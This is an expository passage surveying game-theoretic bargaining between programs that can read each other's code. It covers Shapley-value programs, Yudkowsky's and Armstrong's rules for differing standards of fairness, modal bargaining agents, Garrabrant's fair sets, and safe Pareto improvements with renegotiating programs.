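1. For every group of players, calculate the group's security value, which is the largest total payoff that it can guarantee itself with mixed strategies.
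2. Sort the other players into friends, whose programs are exact copies of this one, and enemies.
3. If there are no enemies, play the joint action with the largest total, then make payments so that each player ends up with their Shapley value, calculated from the security values.
4. If there are enemies, play so as to hold their combined payoff to their security value.

In the running game, a single player's security value is their minimax level, so the Shapley value is again (4.075, 3.925). The programs would play (C,C), and player 2 would pay player 1 0.075. Like the other methods based on minimax levels, this method rewards a player for having a harmful action such as D.

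Slepnev noticed how much the result depends on the way we measure what a player can get alone. If player 1 had to choose a pure action first and player 2 could respond to it, player 1 could guarantee only 0. If player 2 had to choose first, player 1 could guarantee 1. The numbers for player 2 are also 0 and 1, so both methods give (4,4) in this game. Slepnev constructed another game where the two methods give opposite answers about which player owes the other a penny. The program uses mixed strategies because, by the minimax theorem, they remove the difference between moving first and second. But they also change the agreement in the first game from (4,4) to (4.075, 3.925).

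To show that copies of the program form an equilibrium, Slepnev compared what players get by deviating with what they get by complying. The fourth step limits a deviator to at most their security value. Two separate groups can always guarantee at least as much together as apart, so a player who joins a group adds at least their own security value to its total. The Shapley value is an average of such additions, so it never gives a player less than their security value.

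Slepnev claimed that the same was true of groups. If several players deviated together, their combined payoff could not exceed the group's security value, and he thought the Shapley value would always give them at least that much. *Freaky unfairness* gives a counterexample. Three players each nominate one of the three, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. A single player can't guarantee anything, but any two can guarantee $300 by both nominating the same one of them. The Shapley value gives each player $100, but two players who submit other programs can get $150 each.

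No other division would fix this. For each pair to receive $300, the three pairs' totals would have to add up to $900, but each player belongs to two pairs, so the totals add up to only $600. The core of a game is the set of divisions that give every group at least its security value, and in this game it is empty. When the core is empty, some group can always gain by deviating, whatever programs the players have submitted. When it isn't, the program can work, although it may have to use a division from the core instead of the Shapley value.

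Slepnev accepted the correction. Another commenter then pointed out that the example refutes only the stronger claim that no group can gain by deviating together, which is the property that defines a strong Nash equilibrium. In the voting game, a player who deviates alone gets nothing instead of $100, so the copies still form an ordinary Nash equilibrium. As benelliott remarked, it is one of infinitely many. With two players, no group can gain by deviating together, because the only group is the pair, and it already receives the largest total.

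The program doesn't apply if the players can't pay each other. Slepnev expected such games to have several efficient equilibria, with no clear way to rank them. He observed that programs which know each other's code could follow any rule they agreed on, such as playing chess to decide who gets the money, but a good chess player and a bad one would not both agree to that rule.

### Could maximising utility settle the choice?

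Slepnev wrote a fairness rule into his programs. In later online discussions, people looked for a program that would try only to maximise its own payoff and still play well against copies of itself. One proposed program searches for proofs of what follows from each of its possible actions, then picks the action with the best result. In a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, it might prove that a copy of itself will act as it does, so cooperating gives it a higher payoff than defecting. Slepnev saw no way to make this reasoning work if the payoffs are even slightly asymmetric.

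Another participant suggested a program that plays its minimax strategy unless it can prove that its other action would give it a higher payoff. This program handles the Prisoner's Dilemma and defects against a program that always cooperates. But it applies only to games in which each player has two actions. Slepnev pointed out that with more actions, someone has to decide which one the program should try to justify, and that decision again determines the agreement.

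He also objected to programs that give a best reply to every opponent. Suppose two players each name a whole number of dollars, and each gets the amount they named if the two amounts add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. A program might name 5 against its own copy but give the best reply to simpler programs, so it would name 1 against a program that always names 9. The other player would then do better by submitting the program that always names 9, so the first program isn't in equilibrium with itself. One reply was that naming 1 is right if the other program would have named 9 anyway. But if someone wrote that program because they expected a concession, the decision to concede helped cause it to be written, and the first program should take that into account. Nobody in the discussion could turn this distinction into a working program.

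Slepnev gave a general argument for thinking it very unlikely that any program maximises utility well enough to cooperate with its copies in every game. If such a program existed, we could let it play both sides of any bargaining problem and call the result the fair outcome. This would give a unique solution to every bargaining problem, including those where the players can't pay each other, which decades of work had not produced. When someone suggested Nash's solution with threats as a candidate, Slepnev tried to derive it from utility maximisation and failed.

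The argument relies on the failure of past attempts, so it doesn't prove that the program is impossible. A program with a built-in fairness rule would also give an answer to every problem that its rule covers. But the argument does show that a program that chose its answers by maximisation alone would need some reason to prefer one efficient equilibrium to another, and the running game provides none. A program that plays (4.5, 3.5) with its copies is a best reply to itself, and so is one that plays (3, 5). If player 1 submits the first and player 2 submits the second, the programs punish each other and the players get (0.75, 0.6).

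## Programs with different standards of fairness

Programs that insist on different agreements, such as (4.5, 3.5) and (3, 5) in the running game, can end up punishing each other even if neither player is greedy. For example, player 1 may have calculated the coco value, while player 2 may believe that failed talks would have ended in (B,B).

The obvious remedies reward exaggeration. A program could offer several deals along the frontier, one after another, but an opponent who reads its code will hold out for the deal they like best. The programs could also toss a coin to choose between the two standards. Player 2 would then expect a payoff of 4.25, but she could raise that to 4.75 by claiming that (2, 6) was fair.

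### Accepting less only if the other side also loses

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule for this problem in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that know each other's source code. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The totals are therefore (8,8) if both defect in every round and (12,12) if both cooperate in every round.

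Suppose player 2's program will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if player 1 cooperates in all four. Under this deal, player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 14, but both get 8 if player 1 refuses. Yudkowsky thinks player 1 should refuse. If player 1's program accepted, everyone who read it would offer this deal, and nobody would offer one that gives both players 12.

The rule takes a standard of fairness as given, here (12,12). A player may accept less than their fair share only if the other player also gets less than what the first player considers the other's fair share. If bargaining fails, the same condition applies with the equilibrium payoffs in place of the fair ones.

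Now suppose player 2 sincerely believes that (11,13) is fair. Player 1 shouldn't accept that, because she would get more than the 12 he considers fair for her, and others could profit by adopting her standard. But he can accept (10,11). Both players do better than 8, and she gets less than she would have got by agreeing to (12,12). She can accept it too, because by her standard player 1 deserved 11 and got only 10. (The point (11,13) is slightly out of reach in this game, since the payoffs total 24 only if both players always cooperate, but the argument doesn't depend on that.)

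Yudkowsky imagines each agent preparing a list of outcomes that get steadily worse for both sides. An agent that considers (100,100) fair might continue with (98,99) and (96,98), lowering the other agent's payoff at each step and its own by more. The list should stop well above the equilibrium payoffs, which are the last resort. The other agent makes a similar list from its own fair point, and unless one of the standards is extreme, they should be able to agree on an outcome somewhere in between.

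Any calculation of the other side's loss has to account for what they can get elsewhere. Yudkowsky gives the example of a seller who responds to a buyer's unfair demand by selling half as many paperclips at a lower price. If the buyer can get the same offer from another seller, they end up with all the paperclips they wanted for less money, so they gain by making the unfair demand.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

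The same idea works in the ultimatum game, where the responder can only accept or refuse an offer. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) considers two players dividing 10. The responder thinks 5 is fair, and the proposer can predict how the responder will react to each offer. If the responder refused everything below 5, a proposer who honestly thought 4.99 was fair would offer that, and both would get nothing. If the responder accepted everything, the proposer would offer as little as possible.

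Yudkowsky suggests that the responder accept an offer q below 5 with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. For an offer of 4, this is about 83%. The proposer then expects 6 × 0.83 = 4.98, slightly less than the 5 from a fair offer, and the responder expects 3.32. For an offer of 3, Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives an acceptance probability of 71%, which leaves the proposer with 4.97. The proposer never gains by offering less than 5, but a small disagreement about fairness destroys only part of the surplus.

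A commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier post applied this method to the four-round game. Player 1 could accept (11,13) with 80% probability and otherwise defect in every round. Player 2 would then expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, which Player 1 considers fair for her, and Player 1 would expect 10.4.

Proposers need a similar policy. If a responder's program rejects everything below 9, Yudkowsky would offer it 9 with a probability of at most 55%, so that its expected payoff is less than 5. Otherwise everyone would submit such a program. He makes an exception for limits that nobody designed. For example, it would be silly to refuse a field's harvest because the yield was unfairly small.

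People punish low offers more severely than this. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted offers of 5, 4 and 3 with probabilities of 96%, 79% and 45%, so these offers earned proposers 4.80, 4.74 and 3.15 on average. He suggests that this severity could make sense if some people are too lenient. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer 4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts it with probability 90%, offering 3 earns more than offering 5. This could explain the experiments, but the subjects couldn't read each other's minds, and they may simply have been angry.

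The method also requires the proposer to learn the responder's policy before making an offer. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand example in which an employee told their boss, before a performance review, that the chance of staying would be 100% after the best rating, 90% after an average one and 50% after a formal warning. The rating was average, and the roll of a ten-sided die came out in favour of staying. A commenter pointed out that whoever commits first still has the advantage. If a proposer has already fixed an offer of 2, the responder's policy can't change it, and a responder who refuses gets nothing instead of 2. This is less of a problem in a program game, where neither player commits first and each program can read the other's policy.

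### Giving each player what the other considers fair

In the comments on Yudkowsky's earlier post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule. Each player names the outcome they consider fair and receives the payoff that the *other* player's outcome gives them. If player 1 names (12,12) and player 2 names (11,13), player 1 gets the 11 that player 2 considers fair for him, and player 2 gets the 12 that player 1 considers fair for her. Both do better at (11,12) than at (10,11). When the standards conflict, the rule selects the best point that gives neither player more than the other considers fair.

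A player neither gains nor loses by naming a more selfish outcome, because their own standard affects only the other player's payoff. If player 2 named an outcome that gave player 1 only 9, she would still get 12, but he would get 9 instead of 11. One commenter imagined "pirates", who maximise their own payoff and break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other player. Pirates would exploit Armstrong's rule, but even a tiny penalty for unfair standards would deter them. Another commenter worried that a player could threaten to adopt a harsher standard without losing anything.

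Yudkowsky raised a related objection. Suppose most agents insist on a fair point N, but a few would accept a point N′ that is worse for them. If agents lose nothing by claiming N′ against the majority, everyone has a reason to claim it in case they meet one of the few. But when two agents who each claim N′ in their own favour meet, they lose a large part of the surplus. The penalty for claiming N′ therefore has to outweigh what an agent could gain from the few who accept it.

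Armstrong's rule is the special case of Yudkowsky's in which the penalty is zero. In the running game, we can compare it with a rule under which each player insists that for every unit they fall short of their own fair share, the other must fall at least 0.1 short of theirs, both measured by that player's standard:

| Player 1's standard | Player 2's standard | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
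| (4.5, 3.5) | (4.075, 3.925) | (4.075, 3.5) | (4.03, 3.45) |
| (4.5, 3.5) | (3, 5) | (3, 3.5) | (2.83, 3.33) |
| (5, 3) | (3, 5) | (3, 3) | (2.78, 2.78) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 5) | (3, 4) | (2.89, 3.89) |

Without a penalty, the players lose the amount by which their claims exceed the available 8. If player 1 uses the coco value and player 2 uses the ROSE value, as in the first row, they lose only 0.425. With the penalty they lose a little more, but each player has a reason to claim less. When player 1 lowers his claim from 5 to 4, as in the last two rows, he gains 0.11 with the penalty and nothing without it. Player 2 gets most of the benefit in both cases.

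Agents that trust each other's programs have a reason to keep the penalty small, and as it shrinks the outcome approaches Armstrong's. The commenter who imagined pirates therefore called punishing unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation. Another commenter suggested giving the lost payoff to a third agent. If Alice and Bob disagree, each gets what the other considers fair, and Charlie takes the rest. This puts the outcome back on the frontier, but it gives Charlie a reason to bribe one of them to disagree. It also fails if all three must agree on a deal, because nobody is left to take the remainder.

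### Finding the point by searching for proofs

Patrick LaVictoire, one of the researchers behind FairBot, designed programs that carry out such a bargain through proof-based cooperation. He called them modal bargaining agents, after the modal logic that describes what a proof system can prove. He regarded the Nash point as a plausible standard of fairness, but wanted his programs to make deals with agents that used a different standard. For simplicity, he left out the penalty and assumed that the game has only one equilibrium, with payoffs (0,0).

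Suppose the feasible set is the triangle with corners (0,0), (3,2) and (2,3). Program X treats (3,2) as fair, so it accepts any point that gives Y at most 2. Program Y treats (2,3) as fair, so it accepts any point that gives X at most 2. The best point that both accept is (2,2).

The programs consider only a grid of points, whose coordinates are the payoffs from pure actions on the frontier. They test the points in an order fixed in advance, starting with those that are the most grid lines away from the equilibrium:

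1. At (3,2), X looks for a proof that Y will play its part. Y skips this point, so X finds no proof.
2. At (2,3), Y looks for a proof that X will play its part. X skips this point, so Y finds no proof.
3. At (2,2), each program looks for a proof that the other will play its part. By Löb's theorem, both searches succeed, and the programs play (2,2).

If every search had failed, both programs would have played the equilibrium. The search order ensures that they reach the best point acceptable to both first. Any other point that both accept gives neither player more and at least one player less, so it is fewer grid lines from the equilibrium and comes later in the search.

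Each step also needs a stronger proof system than the one before. Y reaches the third step only if its search at the second step fails, so X must be able to prove that failure. A consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that one of its own searches will find nothing. LaVictoire therefore assigns the nth point to the nth system in a sequence in which each system can prove that the earlier ones are consistent. If X tested (2,2) third and Y tested it second, they would use different systems and might never find the proofs they need.

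This is why the programs need a common order, which is harder to agree on if both players are generous. Suppose X thinks Y should have a whole dollar, and Y thinks X should have it. Both accept every division, so they will choose the first on the list, and each gains from an order that starts with its own favourite. One participant in the discussion suggested that an agent should accept only points where neither player gets more than at the point the agent considers fair. That removes the dispute over the order, but another participant noted that these two agents would then have to burn the dollar.

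A further proposal replaced the grid with a descending list of Nash products. Each program has its own fairness line, made up of the points it would accept as its demands fall, and for each product on the list it finds the point on that line with that product. If the list in the example is 6, 4, 0, X's points are (3,2), (2,2) and (0,0), and Y's are (2,3), (2,2) and (0,0), so they agree on (2,2) when they reach 4. Before starting on the list, the programs test whether both can have the same multiple of what they claimed. For example, if each claims only 30 cents of a dollar, each gets about 50 cents.

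Participants disagreed about how much the programs could settle in advance. One suggested that they exchange complete descriptions of the outcomes they consider fair. Each program could then calculate the mutually acceptable point with the largest Nash product, and play its part if it could prove that the outcome would be fair by its own standard. This is simple and extends to more than two players. Another participant objected that the programs should need as little prior coordination as possible, just as two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages. The programs might independently find a natural order or list of products, but they could not find the full shape of another agent's standard that way. The first participant asked what harm more coordination would do, since the programs already had to share a protocol and a source of random numbers.

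In a program game, the dispute matters most when the other program's standard of fairness is hard to work out from its code. Under a later suggestion, the programs don't need a common order for testing points. Each program tests acceptable points at random, favouring those that are better for itself. The first point that both test at the same step will probably be close to the best one that both accept.

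### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) introduces a more general version, which Garrabrant developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. It replaces the search for proofs with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, including programs that use the same device. The oracle's answers have to be consistent with what the programs do in response to them. Often several sets of answers are consistent, so the aim is to choose one that is good for the players.

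In the model from *Cooperative Oracles Nonexploited Bargaining*, each of n players chooses a mixed strategy, and an outcome r lists all of these strategies. Player i has a continuous utility function Uᵢ and a fair set Fᵢ, the set of outcomes in which that player does not regard itself as exploited. A player's fair set may still include outcomes in which it exploits others.

Not every set of outcomes can be a fair set. There must be a function fᵢ that assigns to each outcome r a set of strategies for player i, and Fᵢ must consist of exactly those outcomes in which player i's own strategy belongs to fᵢ(r). The function has to meet three conditions:

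- fᵢ(r) always contains at least one strategy.
- fᵢ(r) is convex, so it contains every mixture of any two of its strategies.
- fᵢ has a closed graph. If a sequence of outcomes approaches r, and strategies from the corresponding sets approach s, then s belongs to fᵢ(r).

Such a function is called a Kakutani map. The conditions imply that, whatever the others do, each player has some response that keeps it from being exploited. So a player can't use a standard that could be met only if the other players were generous.

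The bargaining procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal within F, the set of outcomes that belong to every player's fair set. There may be better outcomes outside F.

The proof that such an outcome exists starts by combining the players' functions into one that assigns to each outcome r all the outcomes in which every player i uses a strategy from fᵢ(r). This combined function is also a Kakutani map, so by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some outcome belongs to the set that the map assigns to it. The outcomes with this property are exactly those in F, so F is not empty. F is also compact because the map has a closed graph.

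Next, we take the outcomes in F that are best for player 1. These exist because U₁ is continuous and F is compact. Among them, we keep those that are best for player 2, and so on through all the players. Any outcome that remains is Pareto optimal in F. If another outcome in F were at least as good for everyone, it would also survive every step, so each player would get the same payoff from both.

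If each player considers an outcome fair exactly when their own strategy is a best reply, F is the set of Nash equilibria. In the running game, F would contain (A,A), (B,B) and the mixed equilibrium. The procedure would discard the mixed equilibrium but have no basis for choosing between the payoffs (3,1) and (1,3).

### Three examples

Garrabrant's examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Their payoffs are U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

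In the first example, each player feels exploited if the other gets more, so player 1's fair set is p ≤ q and player 2's is q ≤ p. Both are valid, since the function min(p, q) produces either set. The two sets share only the outcomes where p = q. In these outcomes each player gets p, so the unique optimum is full cooperation, with payoffs (1,1).

In the second example, each player thinks they should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each therefore claims 1.1 and allows the other 0.8. They also apply a penalty: for every unit that a player falls short of 1.1, the other must fall at least 0.1 short of 0.8. For player 1, this condition is

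0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U₁).

Substituting the payoffs gives p ≤ (40q + 23)/70 for player 1 and q ≤ (40p + 23)/70 for player 2. The two fair sets overlap in a kite-shaped region whose only Pareto optimum is p = q = 23/30, so each player gets about 0.767. Without the penalty, each would get 0.8, so most of the loss relative to (1,1) comes from the conflicting claims.

In the third example, player 1 again considers p ≤ q fair, but player 2 always cooperates and considers any outcome fair in which she does. Since q = 1, both players accept every value of p. The payoffs are (2 − p, 2p − 1), which range from (2,−1) to (1,1). Any change in p that helps one player hurts the other, so every one of these outcomes is an optimum, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily. Player 2 could end up with −1, which is less than the 0 she would get from mutual defection.

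A commenter suggested repeating the procedure on the remaining outcomes until the players were indifferent between them. This doesn't work in general, because the existence proof relies on each player being able to exclude outcomes by choosing their own strategy. Once the players can only choose among points on a frontier, no player controls a separate part of the choice.

Refusing to be exploited at all can also prevent cooperation. Suppose player 1 always cooperates with the same probability as player 2, while player 2 cooperates with a probability 0.01 lower than player 1's, or never cooperates if player 1's probability is below 0.01. The only outcome consistent with both rules is mutual defection. A penalty like the one in Garrabrant's second example avoids this outcome because it lets a player accept some disadvantage as long as the other player also loses.

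### Bystanders with opposed interests

The procedure has a problem with agents who have preferences but no actions. The first example could include a third player who cannot act and whose utility is −U₁ − U₂, such as a jailer who wants the prisoners to do badly. The jailer has no strategy to object to, so their fair set has to contain every outcome.

The three payoffs now always add up to 0, so every outcome is Pareto optimal. Any outcome with p = q passes the test, including mutual defection. This is a serious problem if we want one procedure for all possible programs, because for any program with a utility function there is another with the opposite one.

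Garrabrant's repair is to ignore a player's preferences when the others don't depend on that player. Player i depends on player j if player j's action can affect player i's payoff or standard of fairness, either directly or through a chain of other players. Each player also counts as depending on themselves. Outcome r′ is then a stratified Pareto improvement on r for player i if it meets three conditions:

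- Player i is strictly better off at r′.
- Nobody on whom player i depends is worse off.
- Every player who doesn't depend on player i acts as before.

An outcome in F is a stratified Pareto optimum if no other outcome in F is such an improvement for any player. In the example, the two prisoners depend on each other but not on the jailer. Moving from mutual defection to full cooperation is an improvement for player 1, and the jailer's loss doesn't count. Moving back is not an improvement for the jailer, because the third condition rules out any change in the prisoners' actions for the jailer's sake. Full cooperation is therefore the only stratified optimum.

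With finitely many players, a stratified optimum always exists. To find one, we start with a group whose members depend only on one another, choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal for them, and fix their actions. We then do the same for the next group. If the chain of dependence has no beginning, we have no first group, and a stratified optimum may not exist. In that case, we accept outcomes that are limits of stratified optima.

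The repair is fragile because it treats dependence as all or nothing. A commenter imagined a jailer who must choose one of the prisoners to receive an extra payoff of 10⁻¹⁰. Both prisoners now depend on the jailer, so the jailer's preferences count in full and mutual defection is optimal again. Garrabrant agreed with the objection and had no satisfactory measure of partial dependence.

### Choosing a standard

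If the players choose which standard to give their programs, the penalty affects which choices are equilibria. Suppose player 2's program in the running game claims 5 of the 8 units and allows player 1 only 3. With a penalty, player 1's best reply is to claim 3, because claiming more would lower his own payoff. So among pairs of claims that total at least 8, only those that total exactly 8 are equilibria. Without a penalty, every pair that totals at least 8 is an equilibrium, even claims of 7.4 and 7.25, which leave the players with (0.75, 0.6). The penalty removes the wasteful equilibria, but every efficient split between the minimax levels remains.

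Economists have studied a similar problem, called meta-bargaining, in which each player chooses a bargaining solution and a mechanism combines the two choices. The literature goes back to van Damme's *The Nash Bargaining Solution is Optimal* (1986). According to *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, only one solution is an equilibrium choice in every game under van Damme's mechanism, and the same is true of a mechanism by Chun. Trockel's *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (2002), like van Damme's paper, uses this approach to justify Nash's rule, and extends it to any number of players and all bargaining solutions. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's mechanism can produce outcomes off the Pareto frontier, and modified it to give the same conclusions with better properties. Unlike Yudkowsky's penalty, these mechanisms favour a particular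 standard. But the players must first accept the mechanism, and it takes the disagreement point as given.

Yudkowsky accepted some inefficiency because Armstrong had proved that any bargaining solution that always reaches the Pareto frontier gives someone a reason to misrepresent their utility function. Yudkowsky saw lying about what is fair as the same kind of problem, and wanted to stay as close to the frontier as he could while removing the incentive to lie. Under his rule, two agents whose standards of fairness differ slightly lose only a little. They could try to recover this loss by renegotiating, but expecting to renegotiate may give them less reason to be moderate at the start.

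The rule works with any standard of fairness, so it doesn't determine which one to use. Garrabrant calls the question of what each player should consider fair "still wide open". A commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier post proposed maximising the product of the players' gains over the Nash equilibrium, and claimed that no other reasonable rule was unaffected by rescaling, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is a counterexample. The proposal also assumes that the players agree on which equilibrium to measure gains from. In the running game, two programs could apply this formula starting from (A,A) and (B,B) respectively. The first would consider (5,3) fair and the second (3,5), and under Armstrong's rule they would get (3,3).

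## Incompatible demands and agreements to renegotiate

Armstrong's rule limits the loss from conflicting standards of fairness only if both programs follow it. Without such a rule, each program carries out its plan for failed talks. If the programs use Nash's threats in the running game, the players get (0,−1).

This can't happen in a program equilibrium, because either player could secure more with a different program. But players who submit their programs simultaneously have to guess each other's, and they may guess wrong. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, therefore study subjective equilibria, where each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs about the other's program, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

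### How readable code can encourage hard demands

A threat to hold out works only if the other side believes it. A person who swears to accept nothing below 5 may still back down, but a program with no instruction to back down will hold out, and the other program can confirm this by reading its code. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that this transparency may make aggressive commitments more attractive, although it also lets agents verify cooperative ones.

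DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a time to meet. Meeting in slot 1 gives payoffs of (3,1), slot 2 gives (1,3) and slot 3 gives (1,1). If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0. Player 1 thinks player 2 may have submitted an accommodating program, which picks slot 1 if the other program is "always slot 1" and picks slot 2 otherwise. Against this program, "always slot 1" gets him 3 and anything else gets him at most 1. If she has submitted "always slot 2" instead, his stubborn program gets him 0, while giving in would have got him 1. So he should be stubborn if he thinks the chance of an accommodating program is above 1/3. If player 2 reasons the same way about him, both submit stubborn programs and they don't meet. Stubbornness is tempting here only because the accommodating program can read the other's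 code and adapt to it.

A delay in reading the code has a similar effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each takes time to verify what the other has done, both may bind their successors before either finds out. They could promise to withdraw their demands if these were incompatible. But an AI that made this promise would give the other a reason to demand more, so each might prefer to make its demand unconditional.

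### Replacing the outcome of failure

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, a remedy that doesn't require the players to agree on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer considered people who delegate a game to representatives and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. These people can still accept new instructions that can't make any of them worse off.

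For example, suppose two countries claim a territory worth 10 to each of them. A war would reduce each country's payoff by 3, and country A would win with probability 60%, so the expected payoffs from war are (3,1). The countries could agree that if talks fail, they will hold a lottery that gives A the territory with probability 60%. The expected payoffs from failed talks would then be (6,4), which is 3 more for each country. The agreement doesn't change the outcome if the talks would have succeeded without it.

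This is safe only if both countries keep bargaining as if failure still meant war. Suppose A would have accepted an equal split, because 5 is better than the 3 it expects from war. With the lottery in place, A expects 6 from failure and might refuse the split. If it did, the lottery would leave B worse off, with 4 instead of 5.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea began with "surrogate goals", which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in a blog post the next year. Suppose Alice can pay $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, and Bob delegates his decisions to a program that cares slightly more about a worthless token than about his money. The program gives in to threats against the token as often as it would have to threats against the money. If destroying the token costs Alice less than $500, she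 will threaten the token instead. Bob pays her about as often as before, but when he refuses and she carries out her threat, he loses only the token and she spends less.

There are usually many safe Pareto improvements, and the players may insist on different ones. In the territorial dispute, any lottery that gives A between a 30% and a 90% chance is at least as good as war for both countries. If A accepts only the 60% lottery and B accepts only a fair coin toss, they still go to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It can also be hard to tell whether any improvement exists. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives efficient algorithms for some versions of that question and shows that others are computationally hard.

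### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether players who maximise expected payoff would choose such improvements for themselves. Their simplest renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and a rule that assigns to each outcome another that is at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the default against it.
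2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Apply both programs' rules to that outcome. If the rules give the same result, play the corresponding action.
4. If the results differ, play the action that the default would have played.

A player loses nothing by adding a renegotiation rule to a default program, as long as the other program doesn't punish the addition. Both players do at least as well as before if their two rules give the same result, and otherwise the defaults decide the outcome, as they would have without the rules. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that a program that doesn't end up renegotiating treats a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default.

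The selection problem remains, because the rules have to give exactly the same result. In a second version, each program has a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the default. If the two sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal within the overlap. Otherwise, the default stands.

Suppose the frontier is the line from (6,2) to (2,6), and the defaults lead to (0,0). Player 1 could accept every outcome that gives player 2 at most 2, which includes (6,2). If player 2 accepts only outcomes that give player 1 at most 2, the best outcome they both accept is (2,2). If player 2's program also accepts (6,2), the selection rule picks that. Player 1 can therefore keep his highest demand and still avoid (0,0).

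The programs need to share the selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare choosing it to agreeing on a programming language. They argue that the players have nothing to bargain over in this choice, because under any rule they can reach the same outcome by narrowing their sets until only that outcome remains in the overlap. Programmers who never communicate could still fail to agree on a rule, just as they could fail to agree on the common search order that LaVictoire's programs need.

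Each program must also be able to adjust its set to the other program. Suppose player 1's program would reach (3,1) against one of player 2's possible programs. If player 1 added (2,2) to his set against every program, the selection rule might replace (3,1) with (2,2), and he would get 2 instead of 3. He can avoid this by adding (2,2) only against programs that would otherwise leave him with 2 or less.

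### The Pareto meet minimum

The Pareto meet minimum, a term that DiGiovanni and colleagues take from the economist Matthew Rabin, is the pair of payoffs in which each player gets their lowest payoff on the frontier. If the frontier runs from (6,2) to (2,6), the Pareto meet minimum is (2,2). Each player would get 2 by giving in completely to the other's favourite demand. Armstrong's rule also gives (2,2) if each player claims that their own favourite demand is fair.

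Rabin showed that players who can talk before the game get at least this much if each knows the other's strategy. DiGiovanni and colleagues reach the same guarantee for players whose beliefs may be wrong. They start with any program that a player might use and extend its set of acceptable outcomes. Suppose player 1's program would reach the outcome (x, y) against a particular opponent. The extended program also accepts every outcome that meets two conditions:

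- Player 2 gets exactly y or her minimum on the frontier, whichever is larger.
- Player 1 gets at least x and at least his own minimum on the frontier.

From (0,0), player 1 therefore adds the outcomes from (2,2) to (6,2). Player 2's extension adds the outcomes from (2,2) to (2,6).

Under the theorem's assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well with the extended program as with the original, and if both extend their programs, both get at least the Pareto meet minimum. Player 1 doesn't lose against any program he thinks player 2 might have submitted. If her set contains none of his added outcomes, nothing changes. If it contains some and the programs would otherwise have failed to agree, they now reach an outcome at least as good for both players.

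In the remaining case, the programs would have agreed on something anyway. All the added outcomes are at least as good for both players as that agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the selection rule never makes a player worse off when only such outcomes are added to the overlap, so player 1 does no worse in this case either.

The same reasoning applies to player 2. If both players extend their programs and would otherwise get (0,0), both sets contain (2,2), so the programs can agree on at least one outcome. Neither player has to know in advance which improvement the other will accept.

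The theorem shows only that extending a program doesn't lower a player's expected payoff. Player 1 might expect to do equally well by adding only (6,2). If player 2 added only (2,6), the sets might not overlap and the players would still get (0,0). DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players choose the larger set when they expect the same payoff from both. This assumption is weak, because a player strictly gains by adding (2,2) if he sees any chance of meeting a program that would accept (2,2) but not (6,2), and with which he would otherwise get (0,0).

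### What the players have to believe

The theorem applies to players who commit simultaneously, and Macé and colleagues add that neither player may treat its own choice of program as evidence about the other's. Two copies of the same AI might violate this condition, since each could expect the other to choose as it does. Each player must be able to read the other's program and be certain that it will run as written. The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, although DiGiovanni and colleagues think they could extend the approach to private information.

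The most important assumption is that player 2 won't punish player 1 for extending his program. He must be certain that if her program responds to his extension at all, it will do so only by accepting more of the outcomes he has added. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that the extension gives player 2 no new outcome that is better for her and worse for him than the one they would have reached anyway, so it seems to give her no reason to reject anything she would have accepted without it.

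This defence has a gap, because a player who can count on a fallback has less to lose from a hard demand. Suppose player 2 can settle for (4,4) or demand (2,6), and that failure pays (0,0). Without a fallback, the demand is worthwhile if player 1 will give in with probability above 2/3. If he has extended his program so that refusing pays (2,2) instead, a probability above 1/2 is enough. If she then makes the demand, he gets 2 whether or not he gives in, when he could have had 4.

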